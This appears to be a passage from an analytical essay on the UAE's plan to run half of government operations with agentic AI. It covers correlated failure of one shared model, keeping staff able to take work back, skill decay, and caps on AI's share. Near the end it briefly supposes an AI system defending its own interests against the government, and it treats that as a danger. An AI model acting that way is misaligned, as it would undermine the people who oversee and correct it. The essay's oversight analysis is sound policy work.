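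On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, which gives federal bodies a single secure gateway to AI models, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Two days later the government named 17 technology partners for it, Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap* (2026). The public will use the project mainly through Mira, an assistant that takes requests in ordinary speech and carries out the transaction. Mira opens in March 2027, and officials want every government service on it before the end of that year, Khaleej Times reported in *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027* (2026).

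The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes the Cabinet's own AI system, whose 32 assistants analyse policies and legislation, make recommendations to ministers and monitor how officials carry out their decisions. Al Gergawi's plan also moves half of the government's institutional operations to AI, in areas that include internal audit. AI could then help write a rule, apply it to residents, audit the result and report back to the Cabinet. Each part sounds like sensible modernisation, and a reviewer who assessed them separately could easily miss that AI would be checking work done by AI.

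### The government's case and its critics

The government's case is strongest for the services people use most. Renewing a licence is tedious, the rules are usually clear, and a mistake is easy to correct. Many residents are foreigners who don't read Arabic, and Mira should let them speak to the government in their own language. Al Gergawi insists that AI gives employees more time and does not replace them. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, argues that waiting is also risky, because governments that fall behind face "a widening capability gap" (Khaleej Times, *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services*, 2026).

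The government has also issued some protections. Under an August design guide, an AI agent should explain the steps, get the customer's approval before acting, let her object or make corrections, and pass unusual cases and their files to an employee, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026). The Cabinet has ordered a draft law on AI in health care that is to cover licensing, liability and patients' rights.

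Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, Slovenia's former minister for digital transformation, called the plan reckless in April. They describe speed of adoption as "a vendor's metric". They imagine a single mother who appeals from one automated system to another after an agent freezes her childcare benefit, while her rent falls due. They object that an agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, that a chain of automated steps hides the cause of an error, and that citizens then have to prove the machine wrong.

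They leave out "quality of implementation" when they quote the prime minister's criteria, which is unfair to him. But the official account of how he will judge ministers doesn't mention errors, complaints or successful appeals either. The November strategy does aim to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90 percent, a figure that means little without a baseline. (Al Gergawi's target in May was a 100 percent improvement in the accuracy of decisions. An office that is already right more than half the time can't double its accuracy.)

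The August guide partly answers the example of the mother, if the employee who takes over can change the result and does so before the rent is due. Timing matters even more for residence permits, which are among the first services planned for Mira. Nearly nine in ten people in the UAE are foreigners, and a foreigner who wrongly loses a permit may also lose a job and have to leave the country. A person should approve any refusal of a residence permit before it takes effect.

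How much the plan transfers depends on what counts towards the 50 percent. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, said the target is achievable if AI-assisted services count, but that a lack of trust and accountability still limits full autonomy in complex areas. In April the government spoke of autonomous decisions, while the November strategy refers to "models supported by Agentic AI". Al Hammadi said in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* that a self-assessment will help determine whether a system qualifies as agentic. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026) notes that some of Mira's procedures may still need action by the government body concerned. The UAE could therefore reach its target in 2028 whether officials still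 approve every refusal or approve almost no decisions at all.

Aben Pagar, a consultant on digital risk, wants each system to have a named owner who answers for its performance. In Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, he says that many governance frameworks in the Gulf states are clear as strategy but not yet part of daily operations. Naming an owner for each system is a good start, but someone also needs to be responsible for the combined effect of all the systems.

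### One model in a hundred offices

Suppose a hundred benefits offices each have a 2 percent chance in any year of a serious failure, such as a month of wrong refusals. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly *k* of *n* offices fail, when each fails with probability *p*, is

P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The chance that ten or more offices fail in the same year is about 0.0034 percent, or once in 29,000 years on average. If all hundred depend on one model with the same 2 percent chance of failure, they all fail together once in 50 years on average. The table also shows a middle case.

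| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Years without any failure | Ten or more offices fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, independent system in each office | 2 | 13% | Once in 29,000 years | Practically never |
| Five independent suppliers with 20 offices each | 2 | 90% | Once in 10 years | Once in 300 million years |
| One model for every office | 2 | 98% | Once in 50 years | Once in 50 years |

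The shared model has the best record in most years. A government with a five-year term has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it fail, and may conclude that the emergency plan is a waste of money. With separate systems, some office fails in most years, so people in other offices get practice at helping.

Two arrangements can have the same average number of office failures but do very different amounts of harm, because spare caseworkers can cover only so many offices at once. Say the country has enough spare caseworkers to take over 20 offices. The caseworkers can cover every affected office when one of five suppliers fails, but 80 offices are left without help when the shared model fails. On average, 1.6 offices a year go without help under the shared model and about 0.08 under five suppliers.

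Real systems are rarely either fully independent or fully shared. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two offices' failures, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, the variance of the yearly number of failures is

*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

The standard deviation is 1.4 offices with no correlation, 4.6 with a correlation of only 0.1, and 14 with complete correlation. Offices with different suppliers could easily have a correlation of 0.1 if the suppliers all built on the same underlying model.

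Sharing a central platform gives a hundred small offices a good testing team that they couldn't each afford, and one repair fixes every office. If central testing cut the yearly risk of failure from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the average number of office failures per year would fall from two to one half, and all hundred offices would fail together about once in 200 years. Whether that is a good trade depends on how well people could cope in that year.

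Shared failures can happen without AI. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. Each of these organizations had made a defensible choice of a well-known product. Yang and Zhai warn of a similar risk in entrusting critical decisions to a single AI. FedAI reduces that risk by letting agencies use commercial models or open ones that the government hosts. But agencies reach all of these models through the same gateway, so a fault there could still stop many services at once.

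### What it takes to give the work back

Reversibility is the practical ability to return a function to people after AI has taken it over. The power to withdraw a permission, which staged authorisation provides, is only part of it. An institution needs four things:

1. Skilled staff. Enough people can still do the work, including the difficult cases.
2. Records people can read. A caseworker who opens a file can see what the claimant sent, what the system decided and why. A log of a model's internal steps won't do.
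3. Legal power. The contract lets the office stop and take its data with it, and the law lets officials decide claims without the system.
4. An alternative supplier. Another system can carry some of the load while the office hires and trains people.

A lack of staff or readable records can prevent an office from returning work from AI to people, even if it has everything else it needs, and money can't fix a staff shortage quickly. Imagine an office that receives 10,000 claims a year and has kept 4 of its 20 caseworkers, each of whom can decide 500 claims a year. If it has to switch off the AI, its backlog grows by 8,000 claims in the first year. If 16 fully trained recruits then arrive, the office can keep up with new claims, but it can't clear the 8,000 old ones until it hires more people.

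Governments have undone automation before. In 2006 Dutch campaigners showed that they could tamper with the voting computers that most municipalities used, and in 2008 the government decided to return to paper ballots. It could do so because almost any adult can learn to count ballots in an evening. Automation would be harder to undo in work such as assessing disability claims, which takes much longer to learn.

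### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. At the end of 2021, the centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths, and doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

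Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

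The drop fits the idea that doctors who get used to a machine's alerts look less carefully without them, but doesn't prove it. There was no comparison group of doctors who went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. The workload, for one, rose from 795 of these examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and hurried doctors may miss more. Even with AI, the rate was only 25.3 percent, lower than at the same centres before they had it. Either the doctors' own performance had fallen by more than the AI improved it, or the patients or working conditions were different. Three months is also too short to tell whether the effect lasts.

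Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. Most could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. An institution that wants its staff to be able to take over should perhaps worry more about whether they can still tell that something is wrong than about whether they remember the forms.

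Later evidence concerns learning rather than forgetting. In an experiment reported by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in January 2026, 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a test afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. But participants who used the AI to get explanations did much better than those who let it write the code. So the loss isn't inevitable, at least among beginners who are trying to learn. A government planning to rely on caseworkers or judges as a fallback would need to know how their skills hold up over several years, and none of these studies followed them for that long.

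### Ceilings on AI's share, and measures of people's

Yang and Zhai want legislatures to cap AI's share of essential institutions but don't propose a number. The UAE has set a government-wide figure for AI's share, but its 50 percent is a minimum. Banking has a similar ceiling that has been tested in practice. International rules limit a bank's exposure to any one borrower to 25 percent of its core capital, because a loan that is safe by itself can still be too large relative to that capital.

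A ceiling does the most harm where AI is more accurate than people. At the error rates in the earlier example, keeping 2,000 routine claims with people would produce 60 more errors a year. A limit on combinations would do less harm than a percentage and be harder to evade. A statute could require people to staff at least one of the three stages of first decision, appeal and audit, and prohibit running the appeal on the model that made the first decision. Under that rule, the office in the opening example could have had its first two approvals but not all four.

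Kulveit and colleagues want ways to measure how much influence people still have. A government could track the share of planted errors that officials catch, the number of people who must agree before a minister can change the system's rules, and the number of days an office needs to resume work by hand. It would learn more from these than from the share of decisions that would have turned out differently if no person had taken part. Like an override rate, that share can be low because the system is excellent or because officials aren't paying attention.

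Collecting these figures takes staff time and may embarrass the people who have to publish them. So far, governments mostly measure adoption. Abu Dhabi, for instance, reports that TAMM uses AI to process 95 percent of requests, but that figure doesn't show how many of the results a person could change. Britain requires central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools. Even this simpler task has gone slowly, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records by January 2025. A register that lists tools separately also doesn't show their combined effect, so an official would still have to work out which offices depend on the same model.

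### Practice by hand and spare suppliers

Practising the manual method is the remedy with the longest record. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Hospitals also practise working without their computers, though not always enough. When ransomware shut down the systems of Ireland's health service in May 2021, staff went back to paper, hospitals cancelled many appointments, and the service needed about four months to restore all its servers.

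A benefits office could work without AI for five of its 250 working days each year. If staff managed a fifth of the normal output by hand, the office would lose four days' work, or 1.6 percent of its yearly total. Some claimants would wait longer, and caseworkers who were out of practice would make mistakes that somebody would have to catch. In return, the office would learn how many claims its staff could decide without AI and which files nobody could follow. At least some of these rehearsals should be unannounced, because an office with three months' notice will borrow staff.

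A second supplier costs more, because the office must pay for, test and maintain two systems. It is also unfair if two claimants with identical facts get different answers from different models. The European Union has tried a version of this remedy in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to plan how they would leave a supplier of critical technology and to consider whether they depend too heavily on one. It doesn't require them to pay for a second supplier in advance, and it doesn't cover benefits offices.

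Two suppliers also protect an office less than the table suggests, because different systems often fail on the same cases. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Language models have more in common than those programs did, including much of their training data. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in 2025 and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. A second supplier therefore protects the office well against an outage, a bankruptcy or a contract dispute, but the office still needs a person for the fisherman's accounts.

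### AI as a fourth actor

Limits and rehearsals are based on the idea that AI is a tool that institutions use. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some advanced systems have become centres of power in their own right. They propose treating these systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises, and designing checks and balances among all four. They don't claim that AI is conscious or should have rights. They reason that the law treats a company as an actor because of what it does, and could treat some AI systems the same way.

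Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that lawmakers keep regulating AI by comparison with older things, like products, platforms or infrastructure, and that each comparison misses part of what is happening. Product law focuses on a system's intended purpose when it reaches the market. Privacy law gives people the right to contest decisions about them. Neither does much to address a gradual shift of power in which every product passes its tests and no individual has a strong complaint. They suggest mapping how five kinds of power move among the actors: economic, epistemic (over knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical.

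The argument is weak where it moves from diagnosis to checks and balances. James Madison argued for separating powers on the grounds that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", so a legislature resists a president because its members have their own interests and offices to defend. A benefits system has no such independence from the ministry that sets its rules or the company that updates it. If the law treated the system as a separate actor, the minister and the supplier could both blame it when something went wrong. Companies at least have owners, assets and directors that a court can reach. A system that did defend its own interests against the government would be a worse problem than the one the proposal is meant to solve.

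No country has tried the arrangement, which would mean redesigning several branches of law at once. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also assume a liberal democracy with a market economy. That assumption excludes the UAE, where a check on the executive would be most useful. A government could adopt the map of power without the rest, and doing so would take a few analysts' time. Applying the map to the Cabinet's 32 assistants would raise the question of who decides which options the ministers never see, which accuracy tests don't cover.
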